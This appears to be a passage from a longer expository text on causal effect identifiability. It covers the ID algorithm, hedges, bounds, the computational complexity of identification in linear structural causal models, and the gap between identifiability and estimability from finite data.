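The ID algorithm is a systematic way to identify causal effects from a graph. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) credits it to Shpitser and Pearl in 2006, with earlier versions by Tian and Pearl from 2002 onward. All versions rely on the c-component ("confounded component"), a group of variables connected by paths of two-headed arrows, to which no other variable can be added. Every observed variable belongs to exactly one c-component. In the front-door graph, the c-components are {X, Y} and {M}.

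For a set C of variables, write Q[C] for the distribution of those variables when an intervention fixes all the others. If C is a whole c-component, Q[C] is easy to compute: list all the variables in causal order and, for each member of C, take its probability given everything earlier in the list. The product of these probabilities is Q[C]. The rest of the algorithm reduces the causal question to quantities of this kind. In the version by Tian and Pearl, which Chen and Darwiche (2025), in *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability*, set out in detail, the steps are these:

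1. Delete X from the graph and keep only Y and its remaining ancestors.
2. Split what is left into c-components C₁, …, Cₘ. The effect is the product Q[C₁] × … × Q[Cₘ], summed over the values of every variable except X and Y.
3. For each Cᵢ, go back to the full graph and the distribution P(V), and shrink the set of variables until only Cᵢ remains. Two moves are allowed. One is to sum out a variable outside Cᵢ that has no arrow to anything still in the set. The other is to keep only the c-component that contains Cᵢ, working out c-components afresh among the variables still in the set.
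4. If every Cᵢ is reached, return the formula. If neither move is possible for some Cᵢ, report failure.

On the front-door graph, step 1 leaves M and Y, which are separate c-components. Q[M] is P(m | x). To compute Q[Y], the algorithm starts with Y's c-component in the full graph, {X, Y}, whose Q is P(x′) P(y | m, x′). X has no directed path to Y within this set because M is not in it, so the algorithm sums over x′ to get Q[Y]. Multiplying Q[Y] by Q[M] and summing over m gives the front-door formula.

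The algorithm can also handle graphs beyond these familiar cases, such as the "napkin" graph, which Plečko and colleagues discuss. Its arrows are Z₁ → Z₂ → X → Y, and Z₁ shares one hidden cause with X and another with Y. No back-door set exists, because blocking the path X ← Z₂ ← Z₁ ↔ Y requires adjusting for Z₁ or Z₂, and adjusting for either opens the path X ↔ Z₁ ↔ Y, where Z₁ is a collider and Z₂ its descendant. Front-door adjustment does not apply either, because there is no variable between X and Y.

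The algorithm succeeds anyway. Step 1 leaves only Y. The c-component of Y in the full graph is {Z₁, X, Y}, so Z₂ drops out of the set. Now Z₁ has no arrow to anything that remains, and the algorithm sums it out. Once Z₁ is gone, no two-headed arrow connects X and Y, so they fall into separate c-components and the algorithm can keep Y alone. The result is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(x, y | z₁, z₂) P(z₁) / Σ P(x | z₁, z₂) P(z₁),

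with both sums over z₁. The investigator may choose any value of z₂. If different choices give different answers from the true distribution, the graph must be wrong, so the formula also provides a partial test of its own assumptions.

### Hedges

The algorithm fails on the bow graph. Step 1 leaves only Y, but Y's c-component is {X, Y}, and X can't be summed out because it has an arrow to Y. The algorithm fails in this way whenever the current set is a single c-component larger than the target and none of its variables outside the target can be summed out.

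Shpitser and Pearl called the structure behind such a failure a hedge. It consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other. Two-headed arrows connect the variables within each group. Each variable has at most one child in its group, and the variables with no children, called the roots, are the same in both groups. Only the larger group contains variables from X. Each root must be in Y or be an ancestor of Y after the arrows into X are removed. In the bow graph, the groups are {Y} and {X, Y}.

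A hedge is a certificate of non-identifiability that others can check. *Enhancing Identification of Causal Effects by Pruning* (2018) explains that whenever a hedge is present, two models exist that give the observed variables the same distribution but disagree about the effect. Models A and B are such a pair for the bow graph. Chen and Darwiche note that binary variables are always enough to build such a pair, and they prove that knowing how many values each variable takes does not by itself make any additional effect identifiable.

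*When does the ID algorithm fail?* (2023) shows that the hedge criterion is incorrect as originally published, although the algorithm is correct and a hedge does arise whenever it fails. The effect of setting several variables at once can be identifiable even when there is a hedge for setting only some of them. For example, suppose X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects Y, and a hidden cause affects both X₁ and X₂. The effect on Y of setting X₁ alone is unidentifiable, because the bow between X₁ and X₂ is a hedge. But setting both variables removes the hidden cause's influence on them, and the effect on Y is then P(y | x₂).

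A failure to identify an effect can also help investigators decide what to measure. Recording the certificates filled in the mechanism behind the arrow from X to Y, which turned a bow graph into a front-door graph. *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) gives an algorithm that looks for arrows where a more detailed description of the mechanism would make an unidentifiable effect identifiable. The added detail must break every hedge on which the ID algorithm could fail, not just the one it finds.

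### What the algorithm guarantees

An identification algorithm is sound if every formula it returns is correct, and complete if it returns a formula whenever the effect is identifiable. Back-door adjustment is sound but not complete, as the training example shows. In 2006 Shpitser and Pearl proved that the ID algorithm is both, and Huang and Valtorta proved the same of Tian and Pearl's version. *Enhancing Identification of Causal Effects by Pruning* points out that each step of the ID algorithm follows from the three rules of do-calculus and ordinary probability theory, so those rules must also be complete, and adding a fourth would not identify any more effects.

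The algorithm is also fast. Chen and Darwiche put the worst-case running time of a procedure that includes it as a special case on the order of n³ for n variables. In their experiments it took an average of 0.06 seconds on graphs with 50 variables. It is therefore computationally feasible to decide whether a causal effect in a known graph is identifiable. Evaluating the formula can take much longer, since a sum over 30 two-valued variables has more than a billion terms.

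The ID algorithm's completeness assumes that the investigator has only the graph and passive observations. Experiments on other variables can make more effects identifiable. Suppose Z affects X and X affects Y, and hidden causes link Z to both X and Y. The effect of X on Y is unidentifiable from observation, but randomizing Z removes its links to the hidden causes, so within the experiment P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)). *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments* (2012) extends the ID algorithm to such cases and proves that do-calculus remains complete for them. Assumptions about the form of the equations can also make more effects identifiable. For example, if the equations are linear, instrumental variables can identify effects on which the ID algorithm fails.

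### Positivity

The formulas fail if some relevant cases never occur, as with the tax incentive that high earners never receive. If surgeons never operated on young people, P(heart attack | operation, young) would be undefined.

Proofs usually assume strict positivity, meaning that every combination of values of the observed variables has positive probability. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If X is an ancestor of Y and the assumptions allow some value of X to have probability zero, the effect of X on Y is not identifiable from any graph. But strict positivity is often stronger than necessary and serves mainly to simplify the proofs. Back-door adjustment requires only that every value of X can occur with every value of the adjustment variables Z that occurs, so some combinations of X,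 Y and Z may still be impossible.

### How often adjustment is enough

Many statisticians work in the potential-outcomes framework associated with Donald Rubin, which has a close counterpart to back-door adjustment but none to the ID algorithm. They argue that graphs like the napkin hardly ever arise in practice. Plečko and colleagues tested a version of this claim by generating random graphs, picking a single X and a single Y, and counting how often each method identified the effect of X on Y. They generated the graphs in six ways, mostly with 5 to 10 variables and sometimes with up to 50.

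In most of these models, back-door adjustment handled more than 85% of the identifiable cases. A slightly stronger test handled more than 99% in every model and at every graph size. This test keeps only Y and its ancestors, then checks that no chain of two-headed arrows leads from X to any of X's children. It covers the front-door graph but not the napkin graph. All methods succeeded less often as the graphs became denser, because a graph with more arrows encodes fewer assumptions.

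The results support the statisticians, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. The back-door count includes pairs in which X has no directed path to Y, so the effect is trivially zero, and excluding those pairs would lower the share. Researchers also don't draw graphs at random, and they may measure a variable like the certificate because it makes an effect identifiable. An investigator who finds no adjustment set still needs to know whether to keep looking for a formula, and only a complete method can determine that.

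### Adding assumptions to the graph

When the ID algorithm fails, the effect may still be identifiable using knowledge that the graph can't express. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) modifies Pearl's definition to compare only models that satisfy stated constraints. These could be logical constraints, which make certain combinations of values impossible, or the whole distribution of the observed variables, if the investigator knows it. Adding a true constraint can remove pairs of models that disagree about the effect but can't add any, so it never makes an identifiable effect unidentifiable. A false constraint can lead to a formula that gives the wrong answer.

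Knowing the distribution matters because Pearl's definition of identifiability requires one formula to work for every distribution the graph allows. Chen and Darwiche give a graph whose effect is unidentifiable in general but identifiable for some particular distributions. In the bow graph, however, the effect is not identifiable for any strictly positive distribution. To test for identifiability under constraints, they convert the causal effect into a circuit of additions and multiplications, simplify it using the constraints, and try to rewrite it using only observed variables. They acknowledge that it is generally difficult to tell whether the circuit's output depends only on the observed distribution.

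In a functional dependency, one variable is completely determined by others, although the investigator need not know how. One example from the 2024 work on functional dependencies is the effect of driving speed on accidents. The legal driving age affects both speed and accidents but is not recorded, and the country affects speed and determines the driving age. The ID algorithm fails here because it allows the driving age to vary within a country. If each country has one driving age, comparing drivers within the same country also holds the driving age fixed, so adjusting for country identifies the effect. This assumption must hold exactly, and it fails for a country whose states or provinces set their own driving ages.

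Functional dependencies can also conflict with positivity. If both country and driving age were recorded, most combinations of the two would have probability zero. Chen and Darwiche therefore specify which positivity assumptions are compatible with a given dependency.

A context-specific independence means that an arrow in the graph has no effect in certain circumstances. In an example from the 2025 work, a company ignores degrees when it sets pay for entry-level staff but not for senior staff. Age and degree are hidden. Age affects years of experience, both age and degree affect job level, and salary depends on degree, experience and job level. The intervention gives everyone at least ten years of experience. Under it, the probability of holding an entry-level job with low pay is identifiable. It equals the share of jobs that are entry-level, which the intervention does not change, multiplied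 by the share of low pay among entry-level staff with at least ten years of experience. The probability of holding a senior job with low pay is not identifiable, because degrees affect senior pay.

Under Pearl's definition, the effect of experience on job level and salary would be unidentifiable, because the data must determine the effect for every outcome. Chen and Darwiche call an effect state-based identifiable if the data determine it for one particular value of the treatment and one particular value of the outcome. Without extra constraints, the distinction makes no difference, because the effect is identifiable either for all values or for none.

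Knowing which values a variable can take does not help by itself, but it becomes useful when combined with independencies that hold only in certain contexts. In an example about flight delays, the unobserved country of departure does not affect the treatment on short flights or the outcome on long ones. Adjusting for flight length identifies the effect if every flight is either short or long, but the effect is unidentifiable if there might be a third category.

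To see how much these constraints add, Chen and Darwiche generated 200 random graphs at each of several sizes. About a fifth of the variables in each graph were treatments and another fifth were outcomes. The table shows how many effects their method found identifiable when each arrow had an 80% chance of being given a context-specific independence.

| Variables in the graph | Graph alone | With independencies: all values | With independencies: one chosen value | Also assuming two-valued variables: all values | Also assuming two-valued variables: one chosen value |
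|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 171 | 171 | 172 | 175 | 176 |
| 20 | 69 | 76 | 95 | 84 | 100 |
| 50 | 15 | 20 | 37 | 25 | 41 |

On the largest graphs, the independencies and the narrower question together raised the number of identified effects from 15 to 37, and assuming binary variables raised it to 41. About four fifths of the effects still could not be identified. The experiment also assumes that the investigator has many correct independencies, which in practice would have to come from knowledge of the subject or from further data.

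The computation also becomes harder. Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen showed in 2019 that deciding identifiability with context-specific independencies and two-valued variables is NP-hard. Their program, DOSEARCH, tries rules in an exhaustive search. With a limit of five minutes per graph, it finished 127 of the 200 graphs with 12 variables in the table's setting, and it timed out on most graphs with 15 or more. Chen and Darwiche's procedure can take exponential time too, so for the experiments they used shortcuts that examine one option at each step instead of all of them. With these, the most demanding test on 50 variables took about four seconds on average. The shortcuts can miss identifiable effects, so the counts in the table are lower bounds.

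### Bounds without further assumptions

An investigator who has no further assumptions to offer can still set-identify the effect. Take the coin data from the bow graph, where X and Y are both 1 in 45% of cases. Setting X to 1 changes nothing in the half of cases where X was already 1, so Y would be 1 in at least 45% of all cases. In the other half, X was 0, and the data don't show what Y would have been if X had been 1. It might have been 1 in none of those cases or in all of them. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95, a range that includes both the 0.9 of model A and the 0.5 of model B. By the same reasoning, P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) lies between 0.05 and 0.55. Subtracting the extremes gives bounds on the effect:

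0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

For two-valued X and Y, these bounds are always exactly 1 apart, half the width of the full range from −1 to 1. The lower bound is minus the share of cases in which X and Y differ (here 10%), and the upper bound is the share in which they match (here 90%). The bounds from the job-training study mentioned earlier, −0.298 and 0.702, are also 1 apart. Because the bounds always include zero, no amount of observational data can establish the direction of an effect in the bow graph without a further assumption. Assuming that X never lowers Y, for example, would raise the lower bound to zero.

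For the training course, the same calculation without the certificates puts the effect between −0.24 and 0.76. Recording the certificates and accepting the front-door assumptions narrows this range to a single value, 0.32. An investigator who thinks that motivated people earn more certificates cannot make those assumptions and so cannot justify the estimate of 0.32.

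## How hard it is to decide whether a causal model is identifiable

When a model's equations can take any form, the ID algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a causal effect is identifiable. Researchers in economics, psychology and biology often assume the equations are linear. This makes more effects identifiable but makes the decision harder, because identifiability then depends on how many solutions a system of polynomial equations has. Nobody has yet published a polynomial-time algorithm that gives the right answer for every linear model.

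### The covariance equation

In a linear SCM, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an error term:

Xⱼ = λ₁ⱼX₁ + … + λₙⱼXₙ + εⱼ.

The coefficient λᵢⱼ is the direct effect of Xᵢ on Xⱼ, and it is zero if the graph has no arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ. The errors are normal with mean zero. The covariance of εᵢ and εⱼ, written ωᵢⱼ, represents hidden confounding, and it is zero unless a two-headed arrow joins Xᵢ and Xⱼ. Let Λ be the matrix of the λ's, Ω the matrix of the ω's, and I the identity matrix. Solving the equations for the X's gives their covariance matrix, Σ:

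Σ = (I − Λ)^(−T) Ω (I − Λ)^(−1).

The superscript −T means the inverse of the transpose. A normal distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariances, so Σ contains everything an investigator can learn from passive observation. The investigator knows Σ and the graph, and wants to recover Λ.

Counting equations and unknowns rules out some graphs. With n variables, Σ has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, each of which gives one equation. The unknowns are n error variances and one number for each arrow of either kind. A graph with more than n(n − 1)/2 arrows therefore has more unknowns than equations, and its parameters are not identifiable. A graph within this limit can still have parameters that are not identifiable. For example, adding an unconnected third variable to the bow graph brings it within the limit but doesn't make the effect identifiable.

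### The instrumental variable formula

Consider the graph X₁ → X₂ → X₃, with a two-headed arrow between X₂ and X₃. In Koopmans's crop market, X₁ could be rainfall, X₂ the price and X₃ the quantity that buyers demand. The covariance equation gives

σ₁₂ = λ₁₂σ₁₁ and σ₁₃ = λ₁₂λ₂₃σ₁₁,

and dividing the second by the first gives λ₂₃ = σ₁₃/σ₁₂. Economists call X₁ an instrumental variable, and the method goes back to Philip Wright's 1928 book on tariffs. If all three variances are 1, σ₁₂ = 0.5 and σ₁₃ = 0.2, the effect of X₂ on X₃ is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

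The trek rule, due to the geneticist Sewall Wright, shows where each covariance comes from. A trek is a path without colliders, and the covariance of two variables is the sum, over all treks between them, of the product of the parameters along each trek. Three treks connect X₂ and X₃: the two-headed arrow, the direct arrow, and the path from X₂ back to X₁ and forward again through X₂ to X₃. Therefore

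σ₂₃ = ω₂₃ + ω₂₂λ₂₃ + ω₁₁λ₁₂²λ₂₃.

If σ₂₃ is 0.7, these terms are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. A regression of X₃ on X₂ would give 0.7, of which 0.4 is the effect and 0.3 is due to confounding.

The formula fails only if σ₁₂ = 0. Then X₁ has no effect on X₂, σ₁₃ is zero too, and every value of λ₂₃ fits the data with a suitable ω₂₃. If σ₁₂ is close to zero, λ₂₃ is still identifiable, but estimates from finite data are unreliable.

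### Three decision problems

Whether this model counts as identifiable depends on how one treats the exception at σ₁₂ = 0. *On the Complexity of Identification in Linear Structural Causal Models* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three problems.

Global identifiability requires that every covariance matrix the graph can produce come from only one set of parameters. The instrumental variable graph fails this test because the treatment's effect on the outcome can't be recovered when the instrument has no effect on the treatment. Global identifiability is easy to decide, but it excludes many useful models.

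A model is generically identifiable if its parameters can be recovered for all but a negligible set of parameter values. The instrumental variable graph meets this definition. Researchers planning a study usually want to know whether their own graph does, since they have a graph but no data yet.

An algorithm for numerical identifiability takes a graph and a covariance matrix that the graph can produce, and decides whether exactly one set of parameters produces that matrix. For the instrumental variable graph, the answer is yes if σ₁₂ is 0.5 and no if it is 0.

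### Solving the equations by computer algebra

The oldest complete method for the generic problem treats the covariance equation as a system of polynomials and simplifies it symbolically. It computes a Gröbner basis, an equivalent set of polynomials from which one can read off whether the unknowns can be eliminated one by one. The procedure resembles the elimination that schoolchildren use on pairs of linear equations. With σ₁₁ = 1, the instrumental variable graph gives the polynomials

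λ₁₂ − σ₁₂ and λ₁₂λ₂₃ − σ₁₃.

Multiplying the first polynomial by λ₂₃ and subtracting the second cancels the term λ₁₂λ₂₃ and leaves σ₁₃ − λ₂₃σ₁₂. Setting this to zero gives the instrumental variable formula. The standard algorithm keeps combining pairs of polynomials so that their leading terms cancel, until no combination yields anything new.

The intermediate polynomials can become very numerous and very long. In the worst case, the running time is doubly exponential, meaning it grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. García-Puente, Spielvogel and Sullivant applied the method to linear causal models in 2010. According to Dörfler and colleagues, they reported running times from a few seconds to 75 days for graphs with only four variables.

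The upper figure probably overstates the difficulty today. In *Efficient Symbolic Computations for Identifying Causal Effects*, Hollering, Misra and Sturma (2026) used current software on a laptop to run the same method on all 715 acyclic four-variable graphs with at most six arrows. It certified 343 as identifiable, usually immediately and always within about 20 seconds per graph. These times exclude the graphs that are not identifiable, so they are not directly comparable with the 75 days. There are more than 100,000 graphs with five variables, and the method did not finish in a reasonable time on many of them.

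### Fast tests that miss some cases

Most practical methods give up completeness for speed. Foygel, Draisma and Drton's half-trek criterion, published in 2012, solves for the arrows into one variable at a time. If a variable V has k direct causes, the criterion requires k helper variables that satisfy three conditions:

- No helper is V itself or shares a two-headed arrow with V.
- A half-trek leads from each helper to a different direct cause of V. A half-trek begins with either an outgoing arrow or a two-headed arrow and then only follows arrows forward. The half-treks must be essentially separate, and a helper that is itself a direct cause needs no path.
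- If a half-trek leads from V to a helper, the coefficients of the arrows into that helper must already be known.

Each helper gives one equation because no two-headed arrow connects it to V. Under these conditions, the k equations are linear in the k unknown coefficients and determine them except at exceptional parameter values. An algorithm can search for suitable helpers in polynomial time by treating the half-treks as routes in a flow network.

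In the instrumental variable graph, X₁ is the helper for X₃. The criterion also handles the linear version of the napkin graph, in which Z₁ → Z₂ → X → Y and Z₁ shares one hidden cause with X and another with Y. Here Z₂ is the helper for Y. A half-trek leads from Y to Z₂ through Z₁, so the effect of Z₁ on Z₂ must be known first, and regressing Z₂ on Z₁ gives it. Subtracting the contribution of Z₁ from Z₂ leaves a remainder R unrelated to the hidden causes, so R can serve as an instrument. The effect of X on Y is cov(R, Y)/cov(R, X).

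A graph that fails the criterion may still contain identifiable effects. *Iterative Identification Closure* (2026) gives an example with four variables, labeled here A, B, C and D. The arrows are A → B → C and D → C, and C shares one hidden cause with B and another with D. The criterion fails for C because C has two direct causes but only one eligible helper, A. But A is a valid instrument for the effect of B on C, which equals σ_AC/σ_AB. The effect of D on C is unidentifiable, and the criterion tests both arrows into C together.

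Later criteria cover more cases. According to Dörfler and colleagues, the auxiliary cutset algorithm of Kumor, Cinelli and Bareinboim (2020) identifies everything that the half-trek criterion and the other general polynomial-time tests can. It still misses some identifiable cases.

Complete and fast methods do exist for some restricted classes of graphs. If the one-headed arrows form a tree, a randomized algorithm by Gupta and Bläser decides generic identifiability in on the order of n⁶ steps. Briefs and Bläser reduced this to order n³ log² n in *Faster Generic Identification in Tree-Shaped Structural Causal Models* (2025). Ignoring constant factors, that is tens of millions of steps for 100 variables instead of a trillion. Most causal graphs aren't trees, however. The graph in the imperfect-adherence study described below isn't one, because the outcome has two direct causes.

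### A complete algorithm that uses limited memory

Dörfler and colleagues gave a complete algorithm for the generic problem that needs only polynomial memory. Such an algorithm can still take exponential time, because it can reuse its memory many times, but this is far less than doubly exponential time.

The algorithm translates identifiability into a statement about real numbers. A choice of parameter values is "bad" if some other choice gives the same Σ. The graph is generically identifiable exactly when the set of bad choices has lower dimension than the whole parameter space. The instrumental variable graph has six parameters (two effects, one error covariance and three error variances). Its bad choices are those with λ₁₂ = 0, which form a five-dimensional set, so the graph is generically identifiable. A choice is bad if there exist real numbers that satisfy certain polynomial equations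 and inequalities. Computer scientists already had algorithms that use polynomial space to test such statements and to find the dimension of the sets they define.

The complexity class ∃R contains every problem that one can translate in polynomial time into the question of whether some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. One example is deciding whether a given number of guards can watch over an art gallery of a given shape. The class ∀R is defined the same way, except that the question is whether all real numbers satisfy the combination. A problem is ∀R-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in ∀R.

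The equation x(x − 1) = 0 restricts x to 0 or 1, so real variables can represent the true-or-false variables of logic. ∃R therefore includes all of NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in ∃R or ∀R can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in either class have no polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody has proved it.

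Dörfler and colleagues showed that generic identifiability is in ∀R, which gives an upper bound on its difficulty. Their algorithm has so far been of only theoretical interest. Hollering and colleagues point out that it also returns only a yes or no, while estimating an effect requires a formula.

### Hiding a hard problem in a covariance matrix

Dörfler and colleagues also proved that the numerical problem, deciding whether a given covariance matrix has a unique solution, is ∀R-hard. They believed this was the first hardness result for any notion of identifiability.

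The proof starts from an arbitrary system of polynomial equations, p₁ = 0, …, pₘ = 0, in the unknowns x₁, …, xₙ. Deciding whether such a system has a real solution is already ∃R-hard when no polynomial has degree above 2. The numerical problem presupposes that at least one solution exists, so the proof first plants one. It adds an unknown y and replaces the system with

- y(y − 1) = 0,
- y xᵢ = 0 for every i,
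- (y − 1) pⱼ = 0 for every j.

The first equation forces y to be 0 or 1. If y is 1, all the x's must be zero, and the remaining equations hold. This is the planted solution. If y is 0, the last group of equations reduces to the original system. The new system therefore has exactly one solution if the original has none, and more than one otherwise. For example, if the original equation is x² + 1 = 0, the only solution is y = 1, x = 0. If it is x² − 2 = 0, there are two more solutions, with y = 0 and x = ±√2.

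The second half of the proof turns this system into a graph and a covariance matrix. Rearranging the covariance equation gives

Ω = (I − Λ)ᵀ Σ (I − Λ).

If no two-headed arrow joins two variables, their entry in Ω must be zero, which gives an equation with the λ's as unknowns and the σ's as known constants. Dörfler and colleagues built a two-layer graph whose one-headed arrows run only from the bottom layer to the top, so that they could choose the σ's for each equation without affecting the others. They chose σ's that reproduce the planted system, then set the variances high enough to make Σ a valid covariance matrix. The planted solution guarantees that the graph can produce Σ. A fast test for unique parameters could therefore be used to decide quickly whether any given polynomial system has a solution.

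Deciding whether a single effect is identifiable is no easier than deciding whether the whole model is. The coefficient that encodes y equals 1 in the planted solution and 0 in every other solution, so it is identifiable only if the original system has no solution.

This result concerns the worst case. The proof uses matrices in which every covariance between different variables is exactly −1, 0 or 1, and it depends on those exact values. Real data would almost never produce such a matrix, so the proof doesn't show that the problem is hard for typical covariance matrices. It also leaves the generic problem open, because that problem ignores exceptional matrices.

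Dörfler and colleagues conjectured that the generic problem is also ∀R-hard. The question still appears to be open. Briefs and Bläser called generic identification an open problem in 2025. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, cite the earlier work for the hardness of the numerical problem, but only for an upper bound on the complexity of the generic one.

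Zubia and Jansen found a similar pattern in hidden Markov models, where an unobserved state changes at random over time and produces the observations. They planted a solution in much the same way to prove that deciding whether a given model is identifiable within a family is ∀R-hard, even for some families with a simple form. They also gave polynomial-space algorithms for several versions of the problem, including the generic version, whose hardness they left open.

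### Formulas up to a fixed degree

Hollering and colleagues took a more practical approach, with an algorithm that looks for simple formulas first. An effect is rationally identifiable if it equals a ratio of two polynomials in the covariances, as in the instrumental variable formula. Rational identifiability is slightly stronger than having a unique value. For instance, if σ = θ³, then σ determines θ, but θ is the cube root of σ, which is not a ratio of polynomials in σ.

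Their example is a trial in which patients don't always take the treatment they are assigned. L is a patient's condition at the start, T the assigned dose, A the dose the patient actually takes, and Y the outcome. Doctors assign T at random, but with probabilities that depend on L. The arrows are L → T → A → Y and L → Y, and a hidden cause affects both A and Y. The ordinary Gröbner method gives the effect of the dose taken as

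λ_AY = (σ_LT σ_LY − σ_LL σ_TY) / (σ_LT σ_LA − σ_LL σ_TA).

If the direct effect of L on Y is already known, a shorter formula is enough:

λ_AY = (σ_TY − λ_LY σ_LT) / σ_TA.

Suppose σ_LL = 1, σ_LT = 0.5, σ_LA = 0.4, σ_LY = 0.5, σ_TA = 0.8, σ_TY = 0.55 and λ_LY = 0.3. Both formulas give 0.5. Using T as an instrument without adjusting for L would give 0.55/0.8, or about 0.69. Clearing the denominators turns the first formula into a polynomial equation of degree 3 and the second into one of degree 2.

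The algorithm exploits this difference in two ways. First, it reuses every coefficient it has already identified, which keeps later formulas short. Second, it rewrites the equations so that all terms in an equation have the same weighted degree, with weights based on the lengths of the treks. The Gröbner computation can then work through the degrees in increasing order. Once it has finished a given degree, no simpler formula can appear later, so it can stop there. An ordinary Gröbner computation has no such guarantee and may have to run to the end.

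For a fixed maximum degree d, the running time is quasi-polynomial in the number of variables n, meaning that the exponent grows only as fast as a power of log n. When n is 100, the quasi-polynomial function n^(log₂ n) is about 2 × 10¹³, while the exponential function 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The exponent also depends on d, so raising d sharply increases the running time.

In a second experiment, Hollering and colleagues generated 1,000 random graphs with ten variables and gave each method ten seconds per graph. With formulas up to degree 5, the new algorithm certified 697 graphs as identifiable, compared with 132 for the older method. The table shows four of the graph sizes.

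| Arrows in the graph | Graphs generated | Certified by the older method | Certified by the new method | Average time of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 0.17 s |
| 15 | 82 | 24 | 65 | 0.27 s |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 68 | 0.99 s |
| 25 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 3.81 s |

A positive answer is always correct and comes with formulas, but a negative answer does not rule out identifiability, because a formula of higher degree might exist. Some of the 303 graphs that the new algorithm did not certify may be identifiable, but certifying them would take more time or formulas of higher degree.

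If no variable has more than s direct causes, formulas of degree 2s + 1 (5 for s = 2) are enough for every graph that passes the half-trek criterion. For the auxiliary cutset algorithm, the proven bound is s⁴ + 2s³ + s², or 36 for s = 2. That would be far too high to use in practice, but the degree needed may be much lower. Nobody knows in general how fast the necessary degree grows with the size of the graph. If it never exceeded some constant, the algorithm would decide rational identifiability for all acyclic graphs in quasi-polynomial time. Hollering and colleagues consider this the most important question for future work.

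### Is causal reasoning harder than probabilistic reasoning?

Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2022), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder Than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, argue that these computational difficulties do not come from the causal nature of the problem. They treat inference as a question of whether assumptions and data logically entail a conclusion. In the front-door derivation, for example, the equalities that the graph justifies entail the formula.

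Mossé and colleagues compared formal languages that mention only ordinary probabilities with extended versions that also mention the results of interventions. They found that the difficulty depends on how much arithmetic a language allows:

- If statements can compare only probabilities or sums of probabilities, reasoning is as hard as in ordinary true-or-false logic.
- If statements can compare conditional probabilities, or polynomials in probabilities, reasoning is as hard as solving polynomial equations and inequalities in real numbers.

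Adding interventions changes neither result, because a general procedure translates causal problems into purely probabilistic ones of the same difficulty. Checking whether a set of statements is consistent is ∃R-complete, meaning that it belongs to ∃R and is as hard as any problem in that class. This is true even in a language that can only express that one conditional probability is at least as large as another, and the problem is no harder in the richest causal language studied. Assumptions entail a conclusion exactly when they are inconsistent with its denial, so checking entailment is ∀R-hard, as is deciding numerical identifiability.

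Causal inference is still more demanding in another way, because it needs assumptions that no amount of observational data can supply. The comparison is also between the worst cases of whole languages, and particular causal problems can be much easier, as the ID algorithm shows.

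## Identifiable quantities that finite data cannot pin down

An identifiable quantity is a function of the data distribution, but a finite sample gives only an approximation of that distribution. Some functions magnify small errors in the distribution into large errors in the quantity. If the function is discontinuous, two distributions can be arbitrarily close and still give very different values.

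### Weak instruments

The instrumental variable formula, λ₂₃ = σ₁₃/σ₁₂, can greatly magnify sampling errors when σ₁₂ is small. If all three variables have variance 1, each covariance estimated from 10,000 samples is typically off by about 0.01. When σ₁₂ = 0.5 and σ₁₃ = 0.2, errors of that size leave the estimated ratio between 0.37 and 0.43. When σ₁₂ = 0.02 and σ₁₃ = 0.008, the true ratio is still 0.4, but the estimate could be anywhere from −0.002/0.01 = −0.2 to 0.018/0.01 = 1.8. An error of 0.02 could bring the estimate of σ₁₂ to zero, and the ratio can grow without bound as that estimate approaches zero.

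Economists call an instrument weak if it barely affects the treatment. With n samples, the typical error in the ratio is roughly 1/(σ₁₂√n). Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 400 samples if σ₁₂ is 0.5, 250,000 if it is 0.02, and 100 million if it is 0.001, although the effect is identifiable in all three cases.

An investigator can usually tell that an instrument is weak because the estimate of σ₁₂ is not much larger than its standard error. A cautious investigator can then report every value of β for which X₃ − βX₂ looks uncorrelated with the instrument X₁. In the weak example, if σ₂₃ is 0.7 and the cutoff is two standard errors, every β below 1.4 passes, including negative values of any size. This range reflects the uncertainty in the data but barely constrains the effect.

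### Identifiability and estimability

Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, object to the common use of "identifiable" as a synonym for "can be estimated from data". They draw on the theory of inverse problems, which involve inferring causes from observed effects. In 1902 Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data. Identifiability is only the uniqueness condition. Maclaren and Nicholson call a quantity estimable if it is identifiable and depends sufficiently continuously on the data distribution.

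One of their examples involves no confounding at all, so P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x). For some value of X, let Y be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that Y is at most y is then F(y) = y, and the density of Y, which is the slope of F, is 1 everywhere. Now add a small ripple:

F(y) = y + δ sin(y/δ).

The new density is 1 + cos(y/δ), which varies between 0 and 2 however small δ is. With δ at about 0.001, the two versions of F never differ by more than δ, yet the new density repeatedly reaches 0 and 2 while the other stays at 1. The data distribution determines the density, but no sample size can rule out such ripples because they could be arbitrarily narrow.

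Even an average can be impossible to estimate reliably from finite data when values have no upper limit, because an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can then move the average by any amount. For example, replacing one millionth of a population's incomes with incomes of a billion dollars raises the average by about a thousand dollars, and even larger incomes would raise it further.

Extra assumptions can restore continuity, a strategy mathematicians call regularization. An investigator might assume that the density has no steep slopes, that incomes stay below some maximum, or that σ₁₂ is at least 0.1. A general theorem supports this approach. If a continuous map from parameters to distributions is one-to-one on a compact set, its inverse there is also continuous. (For a finite number of parameters, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary.) But a problem is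 still ill-conditioned if its inverse is continuous but magnifies errors too much to be useful, as it would if σ₁₂ only had to be at least 0.0001.

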